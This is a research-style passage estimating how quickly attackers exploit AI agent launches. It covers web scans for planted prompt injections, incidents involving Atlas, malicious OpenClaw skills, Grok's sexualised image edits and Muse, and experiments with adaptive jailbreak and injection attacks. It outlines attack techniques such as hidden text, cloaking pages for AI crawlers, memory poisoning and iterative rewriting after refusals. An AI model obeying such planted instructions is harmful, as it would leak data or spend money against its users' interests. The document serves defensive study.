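Security companies have found a few planted instructions with a clear financial motive. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling a working ad checker. The team also found text pushing agents to buy a paid subscription and text recommending a phishing site that imitates a betting platform.

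*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. One gives an agent a PayPal link and the steps for sending $5,000. Another steers agents towards a donation link.

Instructions like these make sense only if some agents can spend money, so they are a sign that the people who plant them adapt to agents' new abilities. They don't show how quickly this happens, because neither company established when the text first appeared or how many pages it had to examine to find it. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and their labels can make the text sound worse than it is. The case Sewani calls the most technically sophisticated is in a comment labeled "AI funnies". Another notice forbids AI systems to answer questions about a page and tells them to write a poem about corn. Sewani classes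 it as denial of service, but Khodayari and colleagues would probably have counted it as data protection.

### Scans from the second half of 2026

More recent scans have looked at places where site owners write specifically for machines. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. In this sample, 7,959 sites sent a header intended for AI systems. Almost all of these headers pointed to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Thirty sites tried to give the AI orders, 22 of them as pranks. The low count is fairly credible because Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security for agents and would benefit from reporting a larger threat.

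The 30 sites found in a tenth of an archive can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures. A sample of that size contains nearly every host with hundreds of affected pages but only about a tenth of the hosts with only one, so the full archive could hold from about 30 to 300 such sites. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions from site operators on 179 hosts in half an archive, but they counted page text as well as headers. There is no sign of a surge in these numbers, though a moderate increase would not be detectable from them.

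Scans have also covered llms.txt, a file in which a site's owner can give AI systems a short guide to the site. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files. According to Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds*, ten files matched the strictest test for instructions aimed at the model. Four of the ten were genuine, and people had inserted all four to make a point. The four amount to about 7 per million files. Signals Corps found two attempts among the files of 113,457 sites, which is a higher rate, but there are too few cases to establish a difference.

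Files written for AI systems are among the most direct channels an attacker could use to reach agents, but by the summer of 2026 hardly anyone was using them for attacks. This is some evidence against a fast, general reaction by attackers to agents. But none of these scans repeated the 2025 search of ordinary page text, where much of the planted text was.

### What the scans leave out

A site can show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) describes how the company SPLX demonstrated this in October 2025 with a single line of code that checks the visitor's name. AI crawlers received invented content and later repeated it as fact. Common Crawl's crawler has its own name, so a site that shows instructions only to one company's agent can give Common Crawl a page without them. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording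 whether they took the crawler for an AI bot, and 136 of them classified it as one. These sites already do the sorting needed to serve bots different text, though the header doesn't show that they serve it.

Common Crawl also skips pages that require a login, which excludes most social media, and it doesn't include private email. Anyone can post on a social network or send an email without owning a website, and agents with access to a mailbox read whatever arrives. If attackers respond quickly to a launch, they are likely to do so through social media or email. Google has left social media for a separate study.

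Phrase searches also miss disguised text. On the page for military glasses, the seller put invisible characters between letters, split sentences across several elements, and encoded some instructions so that they appeared only when a script ran. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook obfuscated or non-English instructions and can't detect text inside images.

Some dangerous text is undisguised because its author meant no harm. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 llms.txt files and found 237 references to software packages that no longer existed, had never existed or had the wrong name. Anyone who registers such a name controls what an agent installs when it follows the file's instructions. The researchers published harmless stand-ins for some of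 the missing packages, and an agent ran one within four minutes. They also found one case in which somebody had already done the same with real malware.

The 237 references are opportunities for an attack, and nearly all were still unused. They occurred at a rate of about 28,000 per million files, compared with about 7 planted instructions per million in Common Crawl's study. A count of suspicious phrases can therefore miss most of the hazard in a set of files. Exposure can also begin quickly, in this case within four minutes, when agents are already following a link, because the attacker doesn't have to wait for them to discover a new page.

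Scans can also count text that is rarely read. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97% of llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. A hostile instruction in one of those files would have raised a scan's count without reaching an agent.

### From pages to sessions

The rate of 2 in 100,000 sessions for the earlier invented agent depends heavily on the assumption that all 8 affected pages per million are hostile.

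Attempts to steal data or run harmful commands appear on at most 151 of the 11,722 pages in the combined collection, or 1.3%. If the share is the same in Common Crawl alone, about one page in 10 million contains such an attempt. With the same five pages per session and retrieval factor of one half, the encounter frequency is 5 × 0.0000001 × 0.5, or one session in 4 million. Including text that promotes products, websites or job candidates raises it to about one in 400,000. A developer who wants the agent to ignore every instruction found in a page could reasonably use the full count, since ignoring a prank takes the same skill as ignoring an attempted theft. The smaller numbers are more appropriate for harm that would justify an expensive precaution.

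Whether an agent sees the instructions also depends on its software. More than half of the affected pages carry instructions in their headers, and an agent never sees these if its reading tool discards headers. Coding agents may well see them, since Andrews found that everyday tasks, such as checking whether a website is working, were enough to show the model headers.

Planted instructions are also unevenly spread. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and higher rates in categories such as job listings, shopping and web hosting. An agent that mostly reads well-known sites should therefore encounter fewer than average, and one that applies for jobs should encounter more. The average of 2 in 100,000 would be the same if 1% of users had job-hunting agents that faced a rate of 2 in 1,000 and everyone else faced none. Training on the average would then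 give planted instructions a hundredth of the correct weight for those agents.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, which is correct for the number of affected pages. But it sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on how often agents encounter those pages, because agents may rarely visit them, and a single page can reach a great many sessions.

### How fast the danger could grow

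The scan would have to find about 194,000 affected pages, instead of 9,676, for the hostile share alone to raise the invented agent's rate from 2 to 40 in 100,000. This would take about five and a half years at the maximum growth rate of 71% a year. It would take a little under three years at Google's rate of 32% a quarter, assuming that all planted text grew as fast as the malicious category. Judging by these rates, the growth of planted text on public pages would not make a forecast inaccurate within weeks of a launch.

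But exposure can rise much faster than the page count. If one new hostile page appeared in 38 of every 100,000 sessions, the agent's exposure rate would reach 40 in 100,000, while the scan's total would rise only from 9,676 to 9,677. Chang and colleagues found that an attacker who prepares text for retrieval can get it in front of agents, so this could happen without a visible change in a scan. Developers therefore can't extend the evidence for slow growth in bulk planting to deliberate attackers.

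The scans also can't link growth to any one release. The archives are monthly at best, and finding a page in one shows only that somebody wrote the text before that date. The text rarely identifies a release either, because an instruction like "ignore all previous instructions" is addressed to any model. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, headers named X-ChatGPT and X-OpenAI carry 19 instructions each, on three hosts. Andrews found two sites whose headers contained strings named after Anthropic's test triggers, and Sewani found a similar string on a third. These headers and strings refer to companies or long-running products, so they don't identify a particular launch.

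The look back shows how easily someone could wrongly link a rise in these instructions to a product launch. The share of pages with an instruction rose by almost 16 percentage points between April and July 2025, more than in the six months before that. The rise amounts to roughly 1,700 pages, and 1,463 pages on just two hosts share the same wording. One or two site owners changing a setting, for whatever reason, could account for most of it. Yet AI companies launch products so often that anyone searching for a cause would find several launches in those three months.

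Hostile add-ons written for one agent are easier to connect to its release than hostile text on ordinary web pages. For ordinary pages, researchers could fetch the same list every week, starting well before the launch, once under the new agent's name and once as an ordinary browser. If hostile text began to appear after the launch, and only for the agent, the release would be the most likely explanation.

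## Case reports: what attackers and users did after particular launches

Unlike monthly web archives, news stories and security companies' reports can date events to the day. They cover four launches between October 2025 and September 2026 in enough detail to separate researchers' demonstrations from actual misuse, and to show roughly how soon after launch each began.

### The Atlas browser

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on October 21, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes a browser as the place where a user's "work, tools, and context come together". An attacker would want to control a browser for the same reason. In agent mode, which only paying subscribers could use at first, ChatGPT clicks and types for the user.

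Security researchers knew how to attack AI browsers before OpenAI launched Atlas. In August, Brave, which makes a competing browser, had shown that Perplexity's Comet would obey instructions hidden in a Reddit post. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI’s New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks* that on Atlas's launch day, a researcher hid pale grey text in a Google Docs file, and Atlas printed "Trust No AI" when asked for a summary. The news site The Register got the same result.

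More demonstrations followed within the week. Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*, reports that one user built a page whose buttons secretly put a malicious link on the clipboard when the agent clicked them. On October 24 the security company NeuralTrust published an attack that used the address bar, where Atlas treated text that only resembled a web address as a trusted command from its user, according to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (2025). Three days later, Paz (2025), in *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*, described a malicious link that writes instructions into ChatGPT's memory, which take effect when the user next asks a question. That attack works in any browser where the user is logged in to ChatGPT, so only part of the danger came from Atlas.

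The day after ChatGPT Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, called planted instructions an unsolved problem and predicted that adversaries would spend significant time and resources on them. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, had complained that the launch materials contained little about such instructions. On December 22, OpenAI announced that it had shipped a retrained model and stronger safeguards. It made these changes because its own automated attacker had found a new class of attacks, not because criminals had used one.

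In January 2026 the security company Zenity told OpenAI that it had found a way to make Atlas send spam to a user's WhatsApp contacts. OpenAI deployed another update, and Zenity published the attack on August 5. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* reports that Zenity found more than 20 flaws in browser agents from five companies, and that Atlas was the best protected of these agents. By then, OpenAI was closing Atlas and moving its features into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives August 9 as the browser's last day.

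None of these accounts identifies a user who lost money or data, but a count of incidents could suggest otherwise. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI harms, classifies the October demonstrations as an "AI incident" rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the harm "is realized as the vulnerability exists and can be exploited". By that rule, every published demonstration adds to the number of harms.

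### OpenClaw's store of add-ons

OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. It became popular under its present name in early 2026. Users can extend it with skills, add-ons that anyone can publish in a store called ClawHub. An installed skill can use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts, so Unit 42 equates installing a malicious one with handing over complete control of the agent's identity.

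According to Secure Blink, attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between January 27 and 29, and by February 1 the total across ClawHub and GitHub had passed 230. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the same time and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. On February 2 or 3, OpenClaw's creator responded by adding a button for reporting suspicious skills.

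A single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of the 341 skills. They were named for ordinary tasks, such as summarizing YouTube videos, and listed another program as a prerequisite. That program was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Macs.

The share of hostile skills in the store was about 15,000 times the rate of 8 pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Without ClawHavoc, it would have been 0.24% (6 of 2,522 skills), one-fiftieth of the actual figure. A developer forecasting the share in mid-January would have needed to know whether one group was about to act, and could not have learned that from any record of ordinary skills.

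Other counts from the same weeks differ. Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender, which found that about 17% of the skills it analyzed from the store's first few weeks were malicious. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that by February 5 researchers had tied 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The counts of 341 and 1,184 don't establish growth over four days, because different teams did the counting and the larger figure may include packages that the store had already removed. Both counts suggest that very few people were responsible.

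VPN Central says that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill. This rule therefore delayed only attackers who had to create an account, and only by a week.

These uploads are the clearest evidence of a reaction in any of the four cases. People publish OpenClaw skills only to reach OpenClaw's users, so the malicious skills can't have been part of a general increase in hostile text. But 12% is the share of listings that were malicious, not how often users encountered them. If each user picked five skills at random, 47% of users would install at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.88⁵). Most people probably install popular skills, though, so the risk depends on how high the malicious ones ranked. The fake prerequisites were also designed partly to deceive the user, and training the agent doesn't protect against a program that the user installs by hand.

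People looking for OpenClaw's leaked files seem to have arrived later. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) describes traffic to a sensor that Bruneau runs, part of a network that records unwanted traffic for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group. On March 10, six weeks after the first known malicious skills, the sensor began receiving requests for files where OpenClaw stores secrets. Every such request in the network's records came from one address, which had been scanning Bruneau's sensor for other things since January 29. The same operator also looked for credentials for Claude, OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It looks as if somebody added a few file names to an existing list, and the result was only 52 requests in five weeks.

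Larger searches for exposed AI systems were not obviously connected to any one launch. SecurityWeek describes a campaign that began on December 28, 2025, and made 80,469 connections in 11 days. It tested access to more than 70 models from eight companies, apparently to find badly configured servers that would give strangers free use of paid models.

### Image editing in Grok

Ordinary users caused the largest wave of misuse among these cases. On December 29, 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained a photo-editing feature. Users could upload a picture of a stranger or a celebrity, have Grok change the person's clothing to underwear or a bikini, and post the result. Software that did this had existed for years, but now it took only a one-sentence request, on a site where millions of people could see the result and copy the idea. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million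 sexualised images in eleven days* notes that Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted some of the early bikini images.

Requests peaked on January 2, four days after the launch. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* reports that Peryton Intelligence, a company that studies online hate, counted 199,612 requests that day.

The best-known estimate of the number of sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 images in the sample (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share of all 4.6 million is about 3 million images.

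With a sample this large, chance would rarely move the estimate by more than about 30,000 images. The definition of a sexualized image affects it much more. CCDH counted images of people in underwear, swimwear or sexual positions, as well as images showing bodily fluids. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not look at the requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok had generated from scratch. The 65% therefore includes some images that harmed nobody. CCDH also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to show children. That estimate is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth.

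The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's average is about 270,000 a day, for people of any sex or age. Both averages are higher than one might expect from Peryton's peak of about 200,000 requests, but a request can produce several images, and Peryton may have counted a narrower kind of request. All three counts are of the same order of magnitude.

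It is harder to estimate how much the launch changed the frequency, because none of these counts gives the share of sexualised images before December 29. Between the successive ChatGPT models that Williams and colleagues studied, changes in inputs shifted misbehaviour rates by at most about 2.5-fold. For the change at Grok to have been that small, at least 26% of its earlier images would have had to be sexualised. That seems unlikely because Grok could not yet edit users' photographs on request in this way, though the share was probably well above zero.

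On January 9, xAI, which develops Grok, let only paying users edit existing images. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. By then several governments had become involved, and Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block the chatbot.

These figures don't show whether the restrictions reduced the requests. CCDH's count stops on January 8, the day before the first restriction. The fall from the peak had started on January 3, so something other than the restrictions, such as users' fading interest, the end of the holidays or the public outcry, must explain the first part of it. Existing images took even longer to remove. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15.

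### Muse and the bots that borrow agents' names

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, book travel, send email and make payments, on September 8, 2026. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes how a researcher looking for flaws in Muse broke into Meta's internal test machines about four months before the launch. Meta paid $300,000 for the report. By November 2 it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, out of more than 630 submissions. One finding was a web page that imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its detection software now catches this attack and 100 variations of it.

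Meta began making Muse's safety warning clearer after an outside researcher found a flaw that could have exposed users' emails and files, The Information reported on September 25. Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Another team, NebuSec, found that it could obtain a user's conversations and stored memories through a single malicious page. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* says that Meta fixed those flaws before NebuSec published them and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

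Researchers' tests can distort a developer's measurements of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the submissions involved planted instructions, that each took 100 test sessions, and that the 2.8 million people who downloaded Muse used it ten times each. The tests would then add 10,000 hostile sessions to 28 million, or about 36 per 100,000 sessions. This would raise a true rate of 2 per 100,000 to an apparent 38, with no change in the danger to ordinary users. A developer can avoid this error by excluding researchers' accounts, if it can identify them.

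The most detailed traffic data come from Cequence, which sells bot protection and so benefits from alarming figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* summarizes Cequence's data for May 16 to November 15. In Muse's first 30 days, 51% of its visits to Cequence customers' websites involved an action such as signing in, booking or buying. Muse made 40% of all such visits by AI agents in that period.

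Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that 8.9% of Muse's requests in a sample from DataDome, a competing company, went to forms, login pages, payment pages and similar pages. This is compatible with the higher figure above, because one visit consists of many requests and may need only one of them to complete a purchase. DataDome also found that traffic from browser agents grew from 12.5 million requests in August to 58.2 million in September. Other products accounted for more than half of that increase, even though Muse had a very successful launch that month.

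Among agents that Cequence had tracked since May, the share of visits involving an action rose from 1.4% to 13%. The number of these visits grew only 3.4-fold, while read-only visits fell by 73%. If read-only visits had held steady, the share would have risen to about 4.6%. A hazard that arises only when an agent acts could therefore become much more frequent per session mainly because people used the agent less for other things.

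Cequence also counted bots that call themselves AI agents while searching websites for passwords, keys and configuration files. Their visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to about 1,450 a day in mid-October, five weeks after Muse's launch. In November 2025 the security company Radware had already warned that websites once let well-behaved bots only read pages, but now have to let agents log in and submit forms. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* explains that a bot posing as an agent can take advantage of the same permissions.

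Other companies have also seen requests that impersonate AI crawlers, but their data suggest that Muse was not the cause. Between July 28 and August 23, before Muse was public, GreyNoise recorded 824 addresses that used the names of crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. None of the addresses belonged to those companies. The software behind the requests had used more than 1,500 names in 90 days, mostly those of ordinary browsers. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* reports 6.3 million requests impersonating AI crawlers on September 23 alone. About 1,600 addresses sent 94% of them, and most belonged to one campaign with a list of 96 file names.

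GreyNoise and Fastly also sell security products, but both measured the practice on their own networks, so it is hard to doubt that the practice is common. Their data don't confirm Cequence's nearly fifty-fold growth, because GreyNoise's cover a few weeks and Fastly's a single day. Fastly counted over 4,000 times as many requests in that day as Cequence did at its peak, so a single campaign could have produced Cequence's whole rise by adding a few of Cequence's customers to its list of targets.

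These impostors hardly matter for a training mix, because they attack websites and never appear in a real agent's sessions. But they do show that attackers respond to the permissions websites give agents in general, which build up over many releases.

### How quickly each group responded

| Launch | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | First demonstration by a researcher | Hours |
| Atlas | First user known to have been harmed | None reported in nine months |
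| OpenClaw's store | First known malicious skills | A few weeks at most |
| OpenClaw's store | More than 300 malicious skills | 5 or 6 days after the first |
| Grok's image editing | Peak in requests | 4 days |
| Muse | First serious flaw found by a researcher | 4 months before launch |
| Muse | First user known to have been harmed | None reported |

The Grok case fits the expectation that opportunistic misusers react fastest. A check that began seven days after release, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.4, would have started on January 5 and missed the peak, which came three days earlier.

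The people who filled ClawHub with malware were almost as fast, but those who plant instructions in bulk on the open web have been slow even to copy published data-theft prompts. The difference is probably because attacking an add-on store requires no new technique. Criminals have hidden malware in other app stores for years, and the fake prerequisite works whether or not the agent follows any instructions. An instruction planted on a web page works only if an agent finds the page, follows the instruction and completes the theft. Attackers therefore seem to move within days when a release gives them a new place to use a method they already know, but take much longer, or may not bother, when they would have to develop one first.

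Developers' responses also differ in speed. OpenAI announced its retrained Atlas model two months after the launch, while xAI's first restriction took 11 days and OpenClaw's reporting button took about a week from the first known uploads. Misuse of Grok had already peaked before xAI's restriction arrived. A new training mix would have taken even longer, unless the developer had prepared it beforehand.

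### Launches that nobody writes up

These four launches are not a fair sample, because journalists and security companies write about a launch when something goes wrong or when a researcher shows that it could. Suppose 5 of every 100 agent launches set off a wave of misuse within a month, and the press covers all five and one of the 95 quiet ones. Someone who reads those six reports would put the risk at five in six, when it is one in twenty.

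Case reports make attackers' reactions look faster than they are. People readily connect a rise in misuse to a launch if it comes within a week, but if attackers need a year to develop a method, other products will have come out in the meantime and few people will trace the attacks back to the original release. Case reports can therefore show that a reaction within days is possible, but they can't establish how long attackers typically take.

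Atlas is the best example here of a feared wave of attacks that seems not to have come. Experts warned in its first week that attackers might empty users' bank accounts, and the browser shut down nine months later without a known victim. This is good evidence against a large wave of successful thefts, but much weaker evidence of how often Atlas encountered planted instructions. Suppose agent mode ran for a million sessions, an invented number, and followed 1.4% of the planted instructions it encountered. At 2 encounters per 100,000 sessions, it would have had 20 encounters and most likely no successful attack. At 40 per 100,000, it would have had 400 encounters and about six successful attacks. Six thefts could easily escape notice, particularly if the victims never learned how they happened, so a developer can't determine from the absence of known victims which of the two frequencies was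 right.

Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports that AI traffic to login pages grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, based on DataDome's records from more than 75,000 customer sites. This gave attackers far more legitimate visitors to hide among. Yet credential stuffing, in which bots try stolen passwords in bulk, stayed flat over the year to June, while other malicious bot traffic grew strongly. The records end before the autumn launches, and attackers have since posed as AI agents. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports that in one week of October, a single marketplace received 414,210 sign-in attempts under the name of a popular consumer agent, all of which failed. The attackers might well have made the same attempts under another name if the agent had never existed, in which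 case its success changed their disguise but not the number of attacks.

A fairer study would list launches in advance, follow each for the same period with the same detector, and publish all the results, including those for launches that no wave followed. Cequence already has some of the data, since six new kinds of agent appeared in its records between September 25 and October 7. But the study would need many launches to rule out a wave. If none followed twenty comparable launches, the chance of one at the next launch could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

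## Experiments and game records in which attackers learn

Case reports seldom include how many attempts failed before one worked, or what the attacker learned from the failures. In an experiment, researchers choose the target and the number of attempts, so they can measure how much attackers gain by studying a model's replies. Records from an online game provide evidence of another kind of learning, in which players copy attacks that have worked on them.

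### Twelve defences that had passed fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against attackers who could revise an attack after seeing it fail. Some of the defences were meant to stop planted instructions, and others to stop jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model helps with something it would normally refuse. The designers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues used stronger automated methods and human participants, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

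Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, obeyed 2% of them on a fixed benchmark and 96% in the same setting when an automated attacker could revise them. The most resistant of four filters that scan text for attacks still failed 71% of the time. One automated attack beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with that information.

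These conditions favored the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see the filters' confidence in each verdict. The 90% figure therefore doesn't predict results for a real product, but it does show that the earlier scores near zero meant little.

A fixed test set understates how often attacks succeed after a release, partly because its writers hadn't seen how the new model responds. It also includes each attack only once, whereas real attackers drop what fails and repeat what works. Suppose two of the 1,000 attacks in a test set work, a success rate of 0.2%. If attackers find those two after the launch and use them in half of their attempts, the success rate rises to about 50%, even though the model is the same and nobody has invented a new attack.

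*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study by the Italian institute AI4I, tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed attack templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attackers that rewrote a request after a refusal, usually with only one or two revisions.

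### What attackers gain from remembering

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested how much an attacker gains from seeing earlier replies. In each of their 21 scenarios, a language model attacks another model through one piece of text, such as a vendor's email or a support ticket. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and has the record of all earlier rounds, while the defender starts each round without it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 battles.

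Attackers won 0 to 1% of battles in the first round, depending on the defender. By the fifteenth, they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. A broader scoring rule, which also counts protected information that the defender repeats while refusing, raises the total from 108 wins to 152.

Some of this increase would happen without any learning, because fifteen attempts offer more chances than one. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

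1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this formula as a baseline for an attacker that learns. In the benchmark, attackers won 3 of the 945 battles in the first round, or 0.3%. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would win 4.7% of battles, less than half of the 11.4% that attackers won. But three wins are too few to tell whether attackers learned, because the true first-round rate could be as high as 0.9%, and fifteen independent attempts at that rate would win 13%.

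Jain and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on three scenarios, giving all attackers fifteen attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that history won none of 36. Part of the difference may come from attackers without a memory repeating themselves, but the number of attempts alone can't explain it. Memory helped Opus much more than GPT-5.4. Opus won 11 of its 18 battles with a memory, and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

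Defenders also benefit from memory. In another experiment, attackers won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that started each round afresh and 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered earlier rounds. Defenders lose this advantage when an attacker can open a new session for every attempt.

The researchers also saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The sequences worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, and on a different model in 12%. An attacker who practises on their own account and then sends a working sequence to other users could therefore do far better than the first-round rate of 0.3% suggests. Real victims would be harder to attack, since their agents would be doing different tasks and some of the replayed sequences contained several messages.

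The weaker transfer between models suggests that a release can make attacks less successful, at least until attackers have practised on the new model. Transfer was very uneven, though. Inputs that had worked against GPT-5.4 also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but inputs that had worked against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Successive models from one company may share more weaknesses than these three do, which would make the drop in success smaller.

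### Success within a given number of attempts

Some developers publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic was the only one of four large developers to do so for planted instructions in spring 2026. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta did not publish rates by number of attempts.

The table compares reported rates with the rates the formula predicts from the first attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures, from late 2025, appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures from February 2026. The others come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. The tests differ, so only the last three rows can be compared with one another.

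| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within more attempts | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

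All the reported rates are below the predictions, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once an attacker has broken the easy ones, further attempts mostly hit scenarios where the model hardly ever fails. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 without extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded when the model was coding, and attackers broke 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each. When the model was operating a computer, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario out of 14. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, attackers would have broken about two-thirds of them in each test.

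Such curves help separate attackers' effort from the model's weakness. A more robust model lowers the whole curve, while more persistent attackers move further along it. Against Opus 4.5, going from 10 attempts to 100 nearly doubles the success rate without any change in the model. A developer that knows only one point on the curve can't tell whether a rise in successful attacks after a launch comes from a weaker model or from more persistent attackers.

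Learning makes a curve rise faster than the formula predicts, and uneven scenarios make it rise more slowly. These effects can cancel, so a curve alone can't show how much attackers learn. The experiment with and without memory is useful because it helps separate the two effects.

To apply a curve, a developer also needs to know how many attempts real attackers make. Anthropic describes its own tests as permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up and risk detection each time they try. This is a good reason to expect few attempts against each victim, but a weaker reason to expect little practice on the attacker's own account. Persistence also raises the encounter frequency. If an attacker sends a victim's agent 100 hostile emails and the agent reads them in 100 separate sessions, that adds 100 encounters.

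*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that successful attacks in a large competition rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the event, so participants as a group did not become visibly more successful. Individuals may still have learned, and the shrinking supply of easier targets may have hidden their improvement. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and participants could adapt what had worked on one model for use against another. For a forecast, the average participant therefore matters less than whether a few very capable people take part. Similarly, one campaign accounted for nearly all the malicious OpenClaw skills in Koi Security's audit.

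### Stronger models as attackers

Attacks from a human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents at Google DeepMind that share notes and have up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the defending model makes a particular tool call unrelated to its user's request. The call is usually harmless, such as logging somebody's blood pressure during a tutoring booking.

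Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust defender, withstood all 320 attempts in 66 of 100 scenarios. The attacker, also running on Argon, broke 13 scenarios within the first 150 attempts and another 21 in the next 170. Unlike most of the developers' curves, Argon's shows no sign of flattening. Three leading Chinese models with public weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each held out in only one scenario.

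Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73 scenarios when the attacker ran on the same model, but the same defender did so in only 34 when the attacker ran on Argon. The release of a strong general model can therefore make agents already in use easier to attack, including those of other companies, and their developers may have had no launch of their own to prepare for.

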